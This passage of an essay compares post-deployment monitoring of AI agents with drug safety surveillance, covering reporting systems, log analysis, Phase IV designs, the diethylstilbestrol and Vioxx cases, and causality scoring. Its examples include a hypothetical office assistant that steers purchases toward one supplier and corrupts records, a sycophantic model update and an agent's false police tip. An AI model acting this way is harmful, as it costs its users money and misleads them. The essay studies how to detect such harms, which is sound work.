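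The paper suggests that likes and reposts on Twitter served as a rough count of how many people had the problem. The problem also suited social media, because it affected many kinds of users and produced funny or shocking screenshots. Around the same time, people on Reddit described relatives who had developed spiritual delusions, apparently over weeks of talking to ChatGPT. Those accounts did not lead to as quick or public a response. The delusions were probably harder to fix than a single bad update, but the paper suggests that Reddit's long personal stories were also less effective at showing a pattern.

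A system for *aggregated individual reporting* would collect reports about one AI system, combine them over time and act on the patterns. The US vaccine database already works roughly like this. By contrast, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau forwards complaints to the companies, which must answer each one. Researchers have found worrying patterns in those complaints, but the findings don't appear to have led to enforcement or legislation.

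It is hard to decide who should run such a system. A developer knows when it changed the product and can fix it quickly, but may ignore or hide bad results. A hospital that uses an AI note-taker can press the supplier for changes and tell its own staff what to watch for. An outside charity is more independent, but knows little beyond what people report and may run out of money. Any of them could receive too few reports, or many misleading ones from people with a grudge. There was no known public system of this kind for AI in mainstream use, so nobody can yet say how serious these problems would be.

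*Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (Dai, Garcia and colleagues, 2026), a study of 137,154 posts from a Reddit forum about the chatbot, gives some idea of what such a system might detect. Posts about using ChatGPT for therapy became more common soon after OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024. A test similar to the one for vaccine reports would have detected the increase by 29 October 2024, about six months before the rollback.

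This result also depends on hindsight, because the researchers selected the therapy category by hand, knowing it had become important. A category for gratitude towards ChatGPT would have raised an alert at about the same time, and few people would have found that worrying. When the researchers used categories based only on posts from the first 16 weeks, their tests for therapy never raised an alert. The quality of the categories mattered much more than the number of tests running at once. An increase in posts about therapy is also not in itself evidence of harm, since many of the people posting said ChatGPT had helped them.

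### Searching the logs

A developer can search every conversation or agent run in its logs, including those that nobody complained about. Anthropic's Clio groups conversations with Claude models by content and has Claude write a description of each group. Analysts can study the descriptions instead of reading private conversations. Clio is meant to find uses that nobody thought to look for, which a test like MaxSPRT can't do because someone must first specify the event to test for. Anthropic's 2026 studies of tool calls and coding sessions extended log analysis from conversations to agents' actions.

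Clio analyses one fixed batch at a time, so it does not by itself raise an alarm when something changes. An analyst could use it to discover a new type of failure, then count that failure every week and test the counts with MaxSPRT. The categories would have to stay the same between counts, or a change in labelling might look like a change in behaviour. A better detector could also create a false trend, as the improved seizure records did.

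Because agents act so often, failures that are visible in the logs can be detected quickly. Suppose an office assistant makes a million payments a week and normally sends 1 in 10,000 to the wrong account, or about 100 a week. Suppose also that the developer plans to monitor a new version until 200 errors would be expected at the normal rate. If the new version increased the error rate by half, MaxSPRT would on average raise a signal by the time about 33 errors were expected at the normal rate, which would take between two and three days. A drug regulator might wait years for as many cases of a rare disease.

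Some events justify an investigation without a statistical test. A single false tip to the police, like the one in Philadelphia, is enough, and a daily search for messages to the police could find it.

Slow harms are harder to detect because they may appear long after the actions that caused them. Feng, Phillips and colleagues (2022), in *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement*, discuss the same problem for hospital algorithms, whose predictions may take years to prove right or wrong. They suggest borrowing control charts from manufacturing. These charts plot a measurement over time and trigger an alarm when it leaves its normal range. Hospitals can chart an algorithm's input data even before they know how patients fare.

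The kitchen firm's developer could similarly chart the share of each customer's orders that goes to its largest supplier, using only the assistant's log. If the same thing happened to hundreds of customers, the chart might show it months before anyone compared invoices. That would give the developer a reason to examine prices while the early logs still existed, though it wouldn't prove that the assistant was doing harm, because some customers might prefer a single reliable supplier.

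### What the logs leave out

The Datalink can connect a vaccination with a later hospital visit because the same health plan usually has a record of both. An AI developer normally has only the equivalent of the vaccination record, while the harm may appear in a customer's accounts, a supplier's lost sales or a user's medical history.

The frequency of a use in the logs also doesn't show how much it matters to people. An OpenAI study found that only 1.9% of ChatGPT messages concerned companionship or social and emotional issues. But in the r/ChatGPT study, Dai and colleagues found emotional engagement in at least 30% of complaints about GPT-5 in the week after its release. The two figures measure different things, and people who post on Reddit are not typical users. Still, an analyst who ranked topics by number of messages would probably have underestimated how strongly some users would react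 when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o.

When someone downloads a model, the usage data go to whoever runs it, as Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop (2024) explain in *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI*. If a large cloud company runs it, a regulator could still ask the company for usage totals. If thousands of people run the model on their own computers, each has only a small part of the data, and collecting enough to be useful would be difficult.

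Access is a problem even when one company has complete logs. Sentinel's data come from organisations that hold medical and insurance records, and the FDA decides what to ask. With AI, the company that made the product usually holds the logs, chooses the questions and decides whether to publish the answers. It may have good reasons to keep the logs private, since they contain users' personal information and could reveal business plans to competitors, but it also has an interest in not finding harm.

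Stein and colleagues argue that governments should request usage data, through voluntary sharing or legislation. They cite the precedent of Britain's Office for National Statistics, which receives combined data from payment companies. They suggest starting with figures such as use by industry and how often AI applications use tools. These figures would help measure exposure, but finding harms would also require queries about what happened during agents' runs.

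Sentinel's design could work for such queries. Developers would keep their logs but convert them to a common format with fields for the model version, each tool call, the age of the agent's memory and any correction by the user. A regulator would write a query, each developer would run it, and only the totals would leave the company. An independent auditor could check the results by adding test runs with known faults and seeing whether the query counted them.

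Finding the kitchen firm's overpayment requires comparing company accounts, and that could work the same way. An accounting-software company that serves thousands of small firms might have both their invoices and the dates they started using the assistant. It could run the comparison itself and return only the totals, as a health plan does for the Datalink.

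## Delayed harms and Phase IV studies

*Latency* is the time from exposure to a product until the harm appears. With RotaShield it was usually a few days. With diethylstilbestrol, a synthetic hormone that doctors once gave to pregnant women, it was about two decades, and the harm appeared in the women's daughters. Few people can connect such a harm to the drug, because the patient never took it herself, her mother may have forgotten it, and the doctor who prescribed it may have retired.

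Doctors most readily suspect a drug when the harm is rare among people who don't take it, looks distinctive and follows soon after the first dose, so latency is only one obstacle to detection.

| Product and harm | Rare without the product? | Distinctive? | Latency | What revealed the link |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thalidomide, shortened limbs | Yes | Yes | Months, visible at birth | Doctors' letters |
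| RotaShield, folding of the bowel | Yes | Yes | Days | Spontaneous reports |
| Diethylstilbestrol, vaginal cancer in daughters | Yes | Yes | About 15 to 22 years | A study of eight patients |
| Rofecoxib, heart attack | No | No | Disputed | Randomised trials |
| Office assistant, overpayment | No | No | Months | Nothing so far |

Diethylstilbestrol's harm was delayed but otherwise easy to notice, and an alert doctor found the link. Rofecoxib, a painkiller, raised the rate of an illness that doctors see every day, and spontaneous reports contributed almost nothing to the discovery of this harm.

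### A cancer in the next generation

From the 1940s, American doctors prescribed diethylstilbestrol to prevent miscarriage. A 1953 study questioned whether it worked, but some doctors may have kept prescribing it into the 1960s, according to *Genital Tract Anomalies and Cancer in Females Exposed in Utero to Diethylstilbestrol* (Sestili, 1977). By later estimates, between two and four million pregnant women in the United States took it.

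Between 1966 and 1969, the gynaecologist Arthur Herbst and his colleagues at Massachusetts General Hospital saw seven young women with clear-cell adenocarcinoma of the vagina. The hospital had never recorded vaginal cancer in a woman under 50. The patients' mothers mentioned diethylstilbestrol when Herbst talked to them.

Herbst, Ulfelder and Poskanzer (1971), in *Adenocarcinoma of the Vagina*, tested the idea on these seven patients and one from elsewhere. For each patient they found four healthy women born at the same hospital within five days of her. They asked all 40 mothers about drugs, smoking, X-rays, bleeding and earlier miscarriages. Seven of the eight patients' mothers had taken diethylstilbestrol during the pregnancy, and none of the other 32 had.

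Coincidence is a poor explanation for this result. Seven of the groups of five contained exactly one exposed woman. If the drug had nothing to do with the cancer, she would have a one in five chance of being the patient, and the chance of the exposed woman being the patient in all seven groups is (1/5)⁷, about 1 in 78,000. This figure overstates the evidence because the test reused the patients who had suggested the idea, but another study soon confirmed the link. The FDA banned the drug's use in pregnancy the same year.

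No ordinary trial would have caught this harm. *A complete durable response of vaginal clear cell carcinoma with pembrolizumab*, a case report, puts the risk at about 1 in 750 exposed daughters. If 3,000 pregnant women had taken the drug in a trial, they would have had about 1,500 daughters, of whom perhaps two would have developed the cancer, at least 15 years later.

### A common illness made more common

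Rofecoxib, sold as Vioxx, reached the market in 1999 as an arthritis drug that was gentler on the stomach than older painkillers. The VIGOR trial compared it with the older painkiller naproxen. Twenty people on rofecoxib had heart attacks, versus four on naproxen, over about 2,700 person-years of treatment in each group.

The published paper left out three of the 20 heart attacks. *Expression of Concern* (Curfman, Morrissey and Drazen, 2005) reported that at least two of the VIGOR paper's authors had known about the missing cases four and a half months before publication. Even without them, the ratio was more than four to one. But the VIGOR paper presented the difference as a benefit of naproxen, and the trial could not rule this out because it had no placebo group. The explanation was unlikely, since naproxen would have had to prevent 80% of heart attacks, far more than aspirin does.

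Better evidence came from APPROVe, a trial designed to test whether three years of rofecoxib would prevent bowel polyps. Half of its 2,586 participants received a placebo. *Cardiovascular Events Associated with Rofecoxib in a Colorectal Adenoma Chemoprevention Trial* (Bresalier, Sandler and colleagues, 2005) reported 46 confirmed heart attacks, strokes and other clotting events on rofecoxib and 26 on placebo, or 1.50 against 0.78 per 100 patient-years, a relative risk of 1.92. Merck, the manufacturer, withdrew the drug on 30 September 2004. *The sad story of Vioxx, and what we should learn from it* (Karha and Topol, 2004) described this as the largest prescription drug withdrawal in history.

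At those rates, a doctor with 50 patients on rofecoxib would see 0.75 such events a year, compared with 0.39 if none of them took it. Nobody could notice that difference in a single practice, but among a million patients it comes to about 7,200 extra events a year.

The reporting databases were also slow to show the harm. Patadia, Schuemie and colleagues (2018), in *Can Electronic Health Records Databases Complement Spontaneous Reporting System Databases?*, searched the WHO's VigiBase for reports of heart attacks in people taking rofecoxib. The combination crossed the usual statistical threshold only in the last quarter of 2004, after the withdrawal. Of the 2,422 reports eventually filed, 93% described heart attacks that happened before the withdrawal but were reported only after the risk became public. The study's listed search terms do not include plain "myocardial infarction", the medical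 name for a heart attack, so it may have missed some earlier reports.

In European health records, the same researchers found a relative risk of 4.5 as early as the third quarter of 2000. They did not adjust for differences between patients, and the relative risk later settled at about 2. They estimate that analysts working at the time would have received the data six months to a year late. Even so, an alert in 2001 would have come three years before the withdrawal.

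### Did the risk begin only after 18 months?

Bresalier and colleagues originally reported that the two groups in APPROVe had similar event rates for the first 18 months and diverged only afterwards. This mattered legally as well as medically because it implied that rofecoxib had not harmed people who took it for less time. By June 2006 Merck faced more than 11,500 lawsuits, and the cardiologist Steven Nissen described the 18-month claim as a key defence, according to CBS News' *Revised Study Reveals Vioxx Flaw*.

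The claim relied partly on a test of whether the relative risk changed over time. The trial plan called for a logarithmic time scale, on which the step from month 1 to month 2 is as large as the step from month 18 to month 36, but the analysts used linear time by mistake. The Pharma Letter's *Merck & Co corrects APPROVe trial analysis* reports that this gave a P-value of 0.01, whereas the planned method gave 0.07, above the usual cut-off of 0.05. The journal's correction, quoted in Errors and Omissions' *A big Vioxx "oops" from the New England Journal of Medicine* (2006), deleted the statements about 18 months from the abstract and the discussion.

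A P-value of 0.07 means that the trial had not established a change in risk over time, not that the risk was constant. CBS News therefore went too far when it reported that the correction revealed a raised risk throughout treatment. Merck continued to say that the risk rose after 18 months. The journal's statistical consultant, Stephen Lagakos, took a position between the two. According to Physician's First Watch (2006), he said the data could not show that a shorter course was safe.

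Lagakos also worried about people who left the trial early, according to HealthDay's *NEJM Issues Correction on 2005 Vioxx Study*. About 32% of the rofecoxib group stopped treatment, compared with 25% of the placebo group. High blood pressure led 25 people on rofecoxib and 7 on placebo to stop. The trial counted events only until 14 days after the last dose, so if these people were also the most likely to have heart attacks, it could have missed the ones that happened later.

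Researchers later tracked down most of the participants, including those who had stopped early. The final analysis, *Cardiovascular events associated with rofecoxib* (2008), used a slightly different set of outcomes and found 59 events on rofecoxib and 34 on placebo. The relative risk, 1.79, did not change substantially over time. The researchers considered this compatible with an early increase in risk, but cautioned that the numbers were too small to show when the risk began, according to MDedge's *Merck Trial Confirms Vioxx's CV Toxicity*.

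Larger studies of health records also suggest that the risk starts early, though their estimates of how early differ. *Risk of acute myocardial infarction with NSAIDs in real world use* (2017) combined data on 446,763 people. The odds of a heart attack were 58% higher within the first week of taking rofecoxib and did not appear to rise further after a month. The drug may not have caused all of this increase, because people can take a painkiller for what is really the first pain of a heart attack. The increase with naproxen was almost the same, at 53%, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that naproxen had protected people in VIGOR. A British study described below found a clear increase only after three months of continuous use.

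If the risk did begin early, rofecoxib's harm was not delayed. It took five years to establish because heart attacks are common and most of the people who had them were at an age when heart attacks are unsurprising. Investigators should therefore not infer from a harm's late discovery that it took a long time to develop.

### Phase IV designs

A *Phase IV study* is a study of a medicine carried out after its approval. The main designs differ in which errors they prevent.

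A **cohort study** follows people who used the product and similar people who didn't. Researchers record who used it before they know who will fall ill, so hindsight can't distort the record. In 1974 the US National Cancer Institute funded a cohort study of diethylstilbestrol that aimed to enrol at least 2,000 exposed daughters, along with unexposed sisters and other women. Sestili, who oversaw the project, describes regular examinations for both groups, usually once a year. If doctors had examined only the exposed women this closely, they would have found more disease in them for that reason alone.

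Cohort studies are inefficient for studying rare harms. *Risk of clear-cell adenocarcinoma of the vagina and cervix among US women* (White, Weir and colleagues, 2022) cites a later cohort in which 4 of 4,822 exposed daughters developed this cancer, against an expected 0.15. That is strong evidence of harm, but four cases are too few to show much about how the risk changes with age.

A **case-control study**, like Herbst's, starts with people who already have the disease and looks back at what they were exposed to. This means it can take only months to investigate a rare disease that appears long after exposure. Its main weakness is its reliance on memory, since the mother of a sick daughter may try harder to remember past exposures than the mother of a healthy one. Using written records avoids this problem.

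*Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib Using Real‐World Data* (Moslemzadeh, Souverein and colleagues, 2026) used British prescription records to compare 3,218 rofecoxib users who had suffered a heart attack, stroke or heart failure with 10,745 users who had not. Everyone in the study had taken the drug at some point, which reduced confounding by indication. The event rate was 18% higher during current use than after people had stopped. With only the data available at the time, the increase would have become statistically significant three years after launch.

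**Self-controlled studies** compare each patient with the same patient at another time, so lasting characteristics such as genes cancel out. Moslemzadeh and colleagues also tried this design and found that 42% of patients had a current prescription in the three months before the event, compared with 29% in earlier three-month periods. The estimated increase in risk was 83%, and it became significant after two years instead of three.

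Bias may partly explain that earlier warning. When a drug is new and its use is growing, patients are more likely to be taking it in a later period than in an earlier one, even if the drug is harmless. This probably inflated the two-year estimate of a nearly fourfold risk. The design also suits sudden events better than harms that build up slowly, because there is no clear point at which a slow harm begins.

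A **registry** is meant to include everyone who uses a product or has a disease, so the results don't depend on who volunteers. White and colleagues used cancer registries covering over 90% of the US population to follow women born in the diethylstilbestrol era up to age 69. They had 3.4 times the expected number of clear-cell cancers at ages 40 to 44 and 1.8 times at 60 to 64, but no excess at 55 to 59. These estimates are very uncertain. The registries also did not record whose mothers had taken the drug, so exposed and unexposed women were counted together. If 3% of the women were exposed and the drug multiplied their risk by 10, the rate in the whole generation would be only 1.27 times normal.

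Registries can also decline before a slow harm has fully emerged. A specialist Chicago registry of these cancers received fewer reports after a US privacy law took effect in 2003, just as many of the daughters were reaching middle age.

Finally, researchers can run a **large randomised trial** after approval. Patients are assigned to treatments by chance, so the groups should be similar even in ways that nobody measured. This matters most when looking for a modest increase in a common illness, because confounding could easily produce the same pattern. The PRECISION trial assigned 24,081 patients to celecoxib (a drug related to rofecoxib), naproxen or ibuprofen. Celecoxib proved no worse for the heart than the other two, but the trial had no placebo group, as RheumNow's *NSAIDs Increase Risk of Acute Myocardial Infarction* points out, so it could not show whether all three drugs were harmful.

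All these designs are better than comparing national trends. *The Tell-Tale Heart* found that hospital stays for heart attacks rose by 18.5% while rofecoxib was on sale, and that the number of stays closely tracked prescriptions of rofecoxib and celecoxib. But around that time cardiologists adopted a broader definition of a heart attack, based on a more sensitive blood test.

### Do companies finish these studies on time?

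In South Korea, companies have had to study many new medicines within four or six years of approval. *Analysis of Mandatory Post‐Marketing Surveillance Studies Supports Revised Regulatory Requirements in Korea* examined 24 such studies, which took an average of 3.8 years. Companies finished 17 of them (71%) on time. The other seven overran by an average of 2.3 years because companies had trouble enrolling patients, and the regulator extended every deadline without penalty.

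In the United States, a *postmarketing requirement* is a study that a company must complete by a set deadline, while a *postmarketing commitment* is voluntary, according to *Premarket Pivotal Trial End Points and Postmarketing Requirements for FDA Breakthrough Therapies*. The FDA can release a company from a requirement if the study is no longer feasible or useful, so auditors have to decide whether a released study counts as finished. *Timing of Confirmatory Trials for Drugs Granted Accelerated Approval* counts a released study as late only if the release came after the deadline.

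Outsiders also have trouble checking on these studies because the FDA removes them from its public database a year after they are fulfilled or released. *Pediatric studies and labeling additions required by the U.S. FDA* had to rely on archived copies of the database and a freedom-of-information request for 24 missing due dates. A regulator that ordered studies of AI agents could avoid this by keeping each study's original deadline, extensions and final result on one permanent public page.

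Even a study that runs on schedule can take years to change anything. APPROVe enrolled its first patient in February 2000, and Merck withdrew rofecoxib more than four and a half years later.

### Slow harms from an office assistant

The kitchen firm's assistant could cause several harms that nobody would notice in its first weeks:

| Delayed outcome | Why it takes time | What to measure |
|---|---|---|
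| Drifting purchasing decisions | Favourable notes accumulate and competitors stop sending quotes | Largest supplier's share of orders; prices paid compared with market prices |
| Slow corruption of records | A wrong warranty date does no damage until an oven breaks | A random sample of records, checked against the original documents |
| Loss of staff skill | Employees can manage without practice for a while, and nobody tests them | How well they choose between quotes without the assistant |

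The corrupted records are the closest match to diethylstilbestrol, because the damage happens early and stays hidden. If the assistant updates 50 records a day and gets 1 in 500 wrong, it adds 25 errors in a working year. If the firm has 5,000 records, a random check of 200 would find one of those errors on average. The firm would probably dismiss it as a typing mistake, but the same check at 500 firms would find about 500 errors and show whether they had a common pattern.

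Loss of skill wouldn't appear in the assistant's logs. The purchasing clerk's decline would become obvious only when the assistant was unavailable and the clerk had to do the work alone.

Medical AI offers few examples to copy. Balendran and colleagues note that many FDA-authorised AI devices lack validation at more than one site, and that even more lack a prospective evaluation, which is planned in advance and carried out as the device is used.

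**Registered deployments** would be the equivalent of a cohort. The developer could enrol 500 firms on the day they start using the assistant, and 500 similar firms that don't use it, then collect their accounts every quarter for a year. It would need to keep following firms that cancel, for the same reason that the early departures mattered in APPROVe. Suppose 100 firms notice that they are overpaying by 10% and leave, while the other 400 overpay by 5%. The average across all 500 is 6%, but a study of current customers would find 5%, and would find even less if more of the badly affected firms left.

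**Staggered introduction** would turn the launch into a randomised trial. A random half of 200 firms on a waiting list could start in January and the rest in July. If changes in supply costs have a standard deviation of about 10 percentage points across firms, the standard error of the difference between the groups is 10 × √(2/100), or about 1.4 points. An overpayment of 6% would be easy to detect, even if it affected every customer equally and nobody complained. The trial needs far fewer participants than a heart-attack trial because every firm provides a cost measurement, whereas only a few patients have heart attacks.

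The comparison works only while some firms are still on the waiting list. Both groups have the assistant after July, so comparing them would not reveal a loss of skill that takes two years. The one-month staged release that suits sudden faults would also be too short to catch the drift in purchasing, which did not become serious until May. Developers would have to persuade some customers to wait longer, perhaps by offering a discount.

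A before-and-after comparison of the same firm is cheaper. It controls for whatever stays constant about the firm, such as its location, but not for changes such as a rise in the price of steel. If the firm's costs rose by 9% and those of similar firms without an assistant rose by 3%, the difference of 6 percentage points is a better estimate of the assistant's effect than the 9%. Switching the assistant off for a month to see whether costs fall would be less informative, because the competitors who stopped sending quotes might not come back.

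Retained logs would allow case-control studies of harms that nobody anticipated. For example, two years after launch, 20 firms might discover wrong warranty dates throughout their records. Investigators could choose 80 similar firms with accurate records and compare the logs of all 100. If 18 of the 20 affected firms had connected the assistant to a particular spreadsheet program, compared with 16 of the other 80, the odds ratio would be (18 × 64) / (2 × 16) = 36, and investigators would examine that connection first.

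Herbst could ask mothers about a pregnancy 20 years earlier, but no one at the kitchen firm will remember which software version ran on a given day. The developer would also need logs from firms that had no problems, and it can't know in advance which ones it will use for comparison. A reasonable compromise would be to keep a short record of the versions, tools and settings used in every run for several years, and to keep full logs only for a random sample of customers.

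### When the version disappears before the result

The main objection to Phase IV studies of AI is that developers often replace a model within months. If a new version of an AI assistant arrives every four months, a one-year study covers three versions, and its conclusions may concern a product that is no longer sold. The drug diethylstilbestrol, by contrast, was the same molecule in 1971 as when chemists first made it in 1938.

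Requiring developers to keep a product unchanged would solve the problem but have a serious drawback. Locking the office assistant for a year would make it easier to study, but its known faults would remain. Balendran and colleagues observe that regulators have mainly approved "locked" medical AI, which doesn't change after approval, though the FDA has been exploring rules for systems that adapt.

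Researchers could instead study families of models, as they study classes of drugs. Rofecoxib's harms were a sensible reason to suspect celecoxib, but the suspicion was only partly justified. In the 2017 analysis, celecoxib raised the odds of a heart attack in the first week of use by an estimated 24%, with an interval that included no increase, compared with 58% for rofecoxib. Results for a family of AI models would be a reason to test the newest member, but not a substitute for testing it. Models with similar names may also differ more in their training than two related drugs do in their chemistry.

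A stronger reply is to study **features that versions share**. The purchasing drift probably depends on the notes file, which survives every change of model. The developer could switch off the supplier notes for a random half of customers and measure overpayment under each version:

| Version | Overpayment with supplier notes | Overpayment without them |
|---|---|---|
| January | 6% | 1% |
| May | 5% | 0% |
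| September | 6% | 1% |

These invented results would give the developer good reason to redesign the notes before releasing a fourth version. If the overpayment with notes had instead fallen from 6% to 3% to 1%, newer models would seem to be less influenced by the notes, and the January result would be a poor guide to how later versions would behave.

Shared features also make it risky to attribute a harm to the version running when someone noticed it. The kitchen firm's assistant began its notes in January, changed models on 3 March and came under suspicion on 28 May. A simple comparison of versions would attribute the habit to the March model, even though it may have come from notes written under the previous model. Drug researchers face the same problem when a patient switches tablets shortly before falling ill, so they analyse the patient's whole history of exposure.

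Developers could also keep old versions of a model for testing. Investigators could then run the January model on saved tasks and check whether its successor makes the same mistakes. This would work well for corrupted records, because the original documents still exist. It would be less useful for purchasing, because investigators can't rerun the past to see how suppliers would have responded to different orders. It also can't reproduce how several months of use affected a clerk's skills.

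These replies don't cover a harm that comes from a quirk of a single model and takes longer to appear than the model stays in use. No study of such a harm will finish in time to protect that model's users, but the result can still help them afterwards. When American doctors stopped giving diethylstilbestrol to pregnant women, many of the exposed daughters were still children, and the National Cancer Institute advised those past puberty to have a thorough examination. Former users of a retired version of the assistant could likewise learn from a study which warranty dates to check.

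## Judging whether the product caused the harm

A trial like APPROVe can show that a drug raises the rate of heart attacks, but not whether it caused a particular patient's heart attack. *AI for Causality Assessment in Pharmacovigilance* (Ohta, Ota and Ohta, 2026) treats these as separate tasks. Clinicians, companies and regulators assess single cases mostly by clinical judgement, sometimes with a standard scale, but they need data on many people to judge whether a drug causes such cases in general.

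The answer for one patient can differ from the answer for patients as a group. Alanazi and Alanazi (2026), in *Oral semaglutide-associated depression in a patient with type 2 diabetes mellitus*, describe a 54-year-old man who became severely depressed twice while taking semaglutide, a diabetes drug. They concluded that the drug was probably the cause. Yet in the trials they cite, 2.8% of patients on semaglutide had depressive symptoms that needed clinical evaluation, compared with 4.1% on placebo. Both findings could be right if the drug improves most people's mood, perhaps through weight loss, and harms a few.

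### Stopping the drug and giving it again

In a *dechallenge*, the patient stops taking the drug and the doctor watches for improvement. In a *rechallenge*, the patient takes it again and the doctor watches for the harm to return. If Mrs Keller's jaundice clears after she stops her tablet, the tablet may have caused it, but so might an infection from which she has since recovered. If the jaundice comes back when she restarts the tablet, coincidence is much less likely.

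In *Aspects to consider in causality assessment of safety signals*, Hammad, Afsar and colleagues (2023) count a positive rechallenge among the strongest evidence in drug safety. They give a positive dechallenge less weight because some illnesses come and go. A dechallenge is impossible to interpret if the patient also receives treatment for the harm.

*Correlation versus Causation* examined 226 reports of liver and bile problems in people taking the painkiller flupirtine. In 14 cases the outcome of restarting the drug (rechallenge) was known, mostly because patients had restarted it without medical supervision. The problem returned or got worse in 13 of them. This is strong evidence that flupirtine was the cause, although people who restarted without trouble may have been less likely to mention it. Improvement after stopping the drug (dechallenge) was harder to interpret. It occurred in 32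 cases with no record of other medicines, but those patients may also have stopped other, unrecorded painkillers at the same time.

Doctors rarely repeat a dangerous exposure on purpose. In *Large Language Models for World Health Organization–Uppsala Monitoring Centre Drug–Adverse Event Causality*, Ha, Kim and colleagues (2026) found a positive rechallenge, meaning the reaction returned when the patient took the drug again, in only 6,228 of about 1.48 million US reports from 2024, or 0.4%.

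### Putting a case into a category

The most common scale for single cases is the WHO-UMC system, developed by the WHO's monitoring programme and the Uppsala Monitoring Centre. It has six categories:

- **Certain**, which according to Ha and colleagues requires a positive rechallenge.
- **Probable**, when the timing fits, the patient improved after stopping the drug and other causes are unlikely.
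- **Possible**, when the timing fits but an illness or another drug could also explain the event.
- **Unlikely**, when the timing makes a link improbable and other explanations are plausible.
- **Conditional**, while the assessor waits for more information.
- **Unassessable**, when the information is too poor to judge and nobody can improve it.

The guidance is deliberately loose, so assessors have to decide how much weight each fact deserves. The Naranjo score, published in 1981, instead gives fixed points for ten questions. A total of 9 or more means "definite", 5 to 8 "probable", 1 to 4 "possible", and 0 or less "doubtful". An unknown answer scores zero. Alanazi and Alanazi scored their patient as follows:

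| Question | Yes | No | This case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Are there previous conclusive reports of this reaction? | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| Did the event follow the drug? | +2 | −1 | +2 |
| Did it improve when the patient stopped the drug? | +1 | 0 | +1 |
| Did it return when the patient took the drug again? | +2 | −1 | +2 |
| Could other causes alone explain it? | −1 | +2 | 0 |
| Did it return when the patient took a placebo? | −1 | +1 | 0 |
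| Did the blood contain a toxic level of the drug? | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| Was it worse at a higher dose or milder at a lower one? | +1 | 0 | +1 |
| Had the patient reacted similarly to the same or a similar drug before? | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| Did objective evidence confirm the event? | +1 | 0 | +1 |
| **Total** | | | **7, "probable"** |

The man had been well for four weeks on 3 mg of semaglutide a day. Within two weeks of moving to 7 mg, his score on a 27-point depression questionnaire rose from 5 to 18. Two antidepressants brought it down to 6 while he was still taking 7 mg, so his later break from the drug was weak evidence of what had caused the first episode.

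After two weeks without the drug, he agreed to restart it at 3 mg. His depression score had reached 12 one week before his doctors raised the dose to 7 mg, and it was 17 two weeks after the increase. They then stopped the drug for good, and his score fell to 4 within four weeks, with no change in his antidepressants. Alanazi and Alanazi acknowledge that about a quarter of the earlier drug was probably still in his body at the restart, which makes the rechallenge hard to interpret. The man also knew that his depression might return, and there was no placebo phase to show whether that expectation affected him.

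Another assessor could reasonably answer "no" to the question about other causes, since the doctors had looked for some and found none. The total would then be 9, or "definite". A sceptic could instead give no points for the rechallenge or the effect of the dose, and refuse to count a questionnaire as objective evidence. That would make the total 3, or "possible".

Severe reactions can also score too low. *A Case Report of Intratesticular Hematoma in a Patient with Reiter’s Syndrome* points out that rechallenge, or giving the drug again, is often unsafe in such cases. Without it, a case cannot receive the points for rechallenge, so a low score may reflect a doctor's caution.

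### How far assessors disagree

The creators of the Naranjo score reported that it greatly improved agreement between assessors, with kappa values of 0.69 to 0.86 out of a maximum of 1. Others have not matched this. In *Development and Inter-Rater Reliability of the Liverpool Adverse Drug Reaction Causality Assessment*, Gallagher, Kirkham and colleagues (2011) had seven assessors use the Naranjo score on 40 suspected reactions in children, and kappa was 0.45. Only 8 of the 280 ratings were "definite", although the assessors all considered several cases definite, such as repeated fevers with low white blood cells during chemotherapy. Gallagher and colleagues also note that nobody had justified the number of points given to each question.

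Gallagher and colleagues designed a flowchart to replace the score, and it reached a kappa of 0.60 on new cases. *Interrater agreement of two adverse drug reaction causality assessment methods* (Mouton, Mehta and colleagues, 2017) tested the flowchart on 48 cases from South African hospitals. Two assessors using it agreed on 22 cases, with a kappa of 0.27. Two others using the looser WHO-UMC system agreed on 34, with a kappa of 0.61. One reason for the flowchart's lower agreement may be that it skips questions, so about half of the assessments never considered rechallenge. The study had only four assessors, all from one department, so it can't show which method is better in general.

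The hardest question is usually whether something other than the product could explain the event. Mouton and colleagues found that pharmacists and doctors answered it differently. Lopez and colleagues compared AI-assisted Naranjo scores with experts' scores and found the least agreement on this question, with a kappa of 0.27. Most of their US reports contained too little information for a firm verdict. Of the 1,562 drug-event pairings, the experts called ten "probable" and none "definite".

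Discussion can help assessors agree. The three experts in the study by Ha and colleagues missed their target kappa of 0.50 in a first trial, talked through their differences, and later reached 0.76. But experts who agree on a rule can all be wrong in the same way, so a database should keep each assessor's reasons as well as the category they chose.

### From single cases to a general conclusion

According to Uppsala Monitoring Centre's *Clinical assessment*, the centre uses the WHO-UMC system for single reports but turns to the Bradford Hill criteria when it assesses a series of them. The British statistician Austin Bradford Hill set out nine considerations in 1965, and rofecoxib shows how they work:

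| Consideration | What it asks | Rofecoxib and heart attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Strength | How much more common is the harm among users? | About 1.9 times as common in APPROVe, counting strokes and other clotting events |
| Consistency | Do different studies agree? | Yes, trials and health records both show a raised risk |
| Specificity | Is the harm tied to this one exposure? | No, heart attacks have many causes |
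| Temporality | Did the exposure come first? | Yes |
| Gradient | Does more of the drug bring more harm? | APPROVe tested only one dose |
| Plausibility | Is there a credible mechanism? | Yes, the drug suppresses a substance that helps prevent clots |
| Coherence | Does the link fit other knowledge? | Yes, the drug also raised blood pressure |
| Experiment | Does changing the exposure change the harm? | Yes, in a randomised trial |
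| Analogy | Do similar products cause similar harm? | Evidence on celecoxib is mixed |

The considerations aren't scored, and there is no threshold to meet. The randomised trial matters far more here than the lack of specificity. Hammad and colleagues warn against using such lists to support a conclusion already reached, and note that a weak association or an unknown mechanism doesn't rule out a real harm.

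They also warn against mistaking a step in the causal chain for a rival explanation. If a drug raises blood pressure and the high blood pressure leads to a heart attack, the high blood pressure does not rule out the drug as a cause. The kitchen firm might blame its overpayment on a lack of competing quotes. But if competitors stopped quoting because the assistant kept ignoring them, the lack of quotes is part of how the assistant caused the harm.

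Long delays and multiple causes weaken both kinds of judgement. Daughters developed cancer from diethylstilbestrol many years after their mothers had stopped taking it, so neither dechallenge nor rechallenge was possible. Stopping a tablet can't undo a heart attack either. Suppose a 68-year-old smoker had one while taking rofecoxib. He would get 2 Naranjo points for the timing and 1 for objective evidence, and lose 1 because smoking could explain the heart attack. His total of 2 means "possible", and it would be the same whether or not rofecoxib was the cause.

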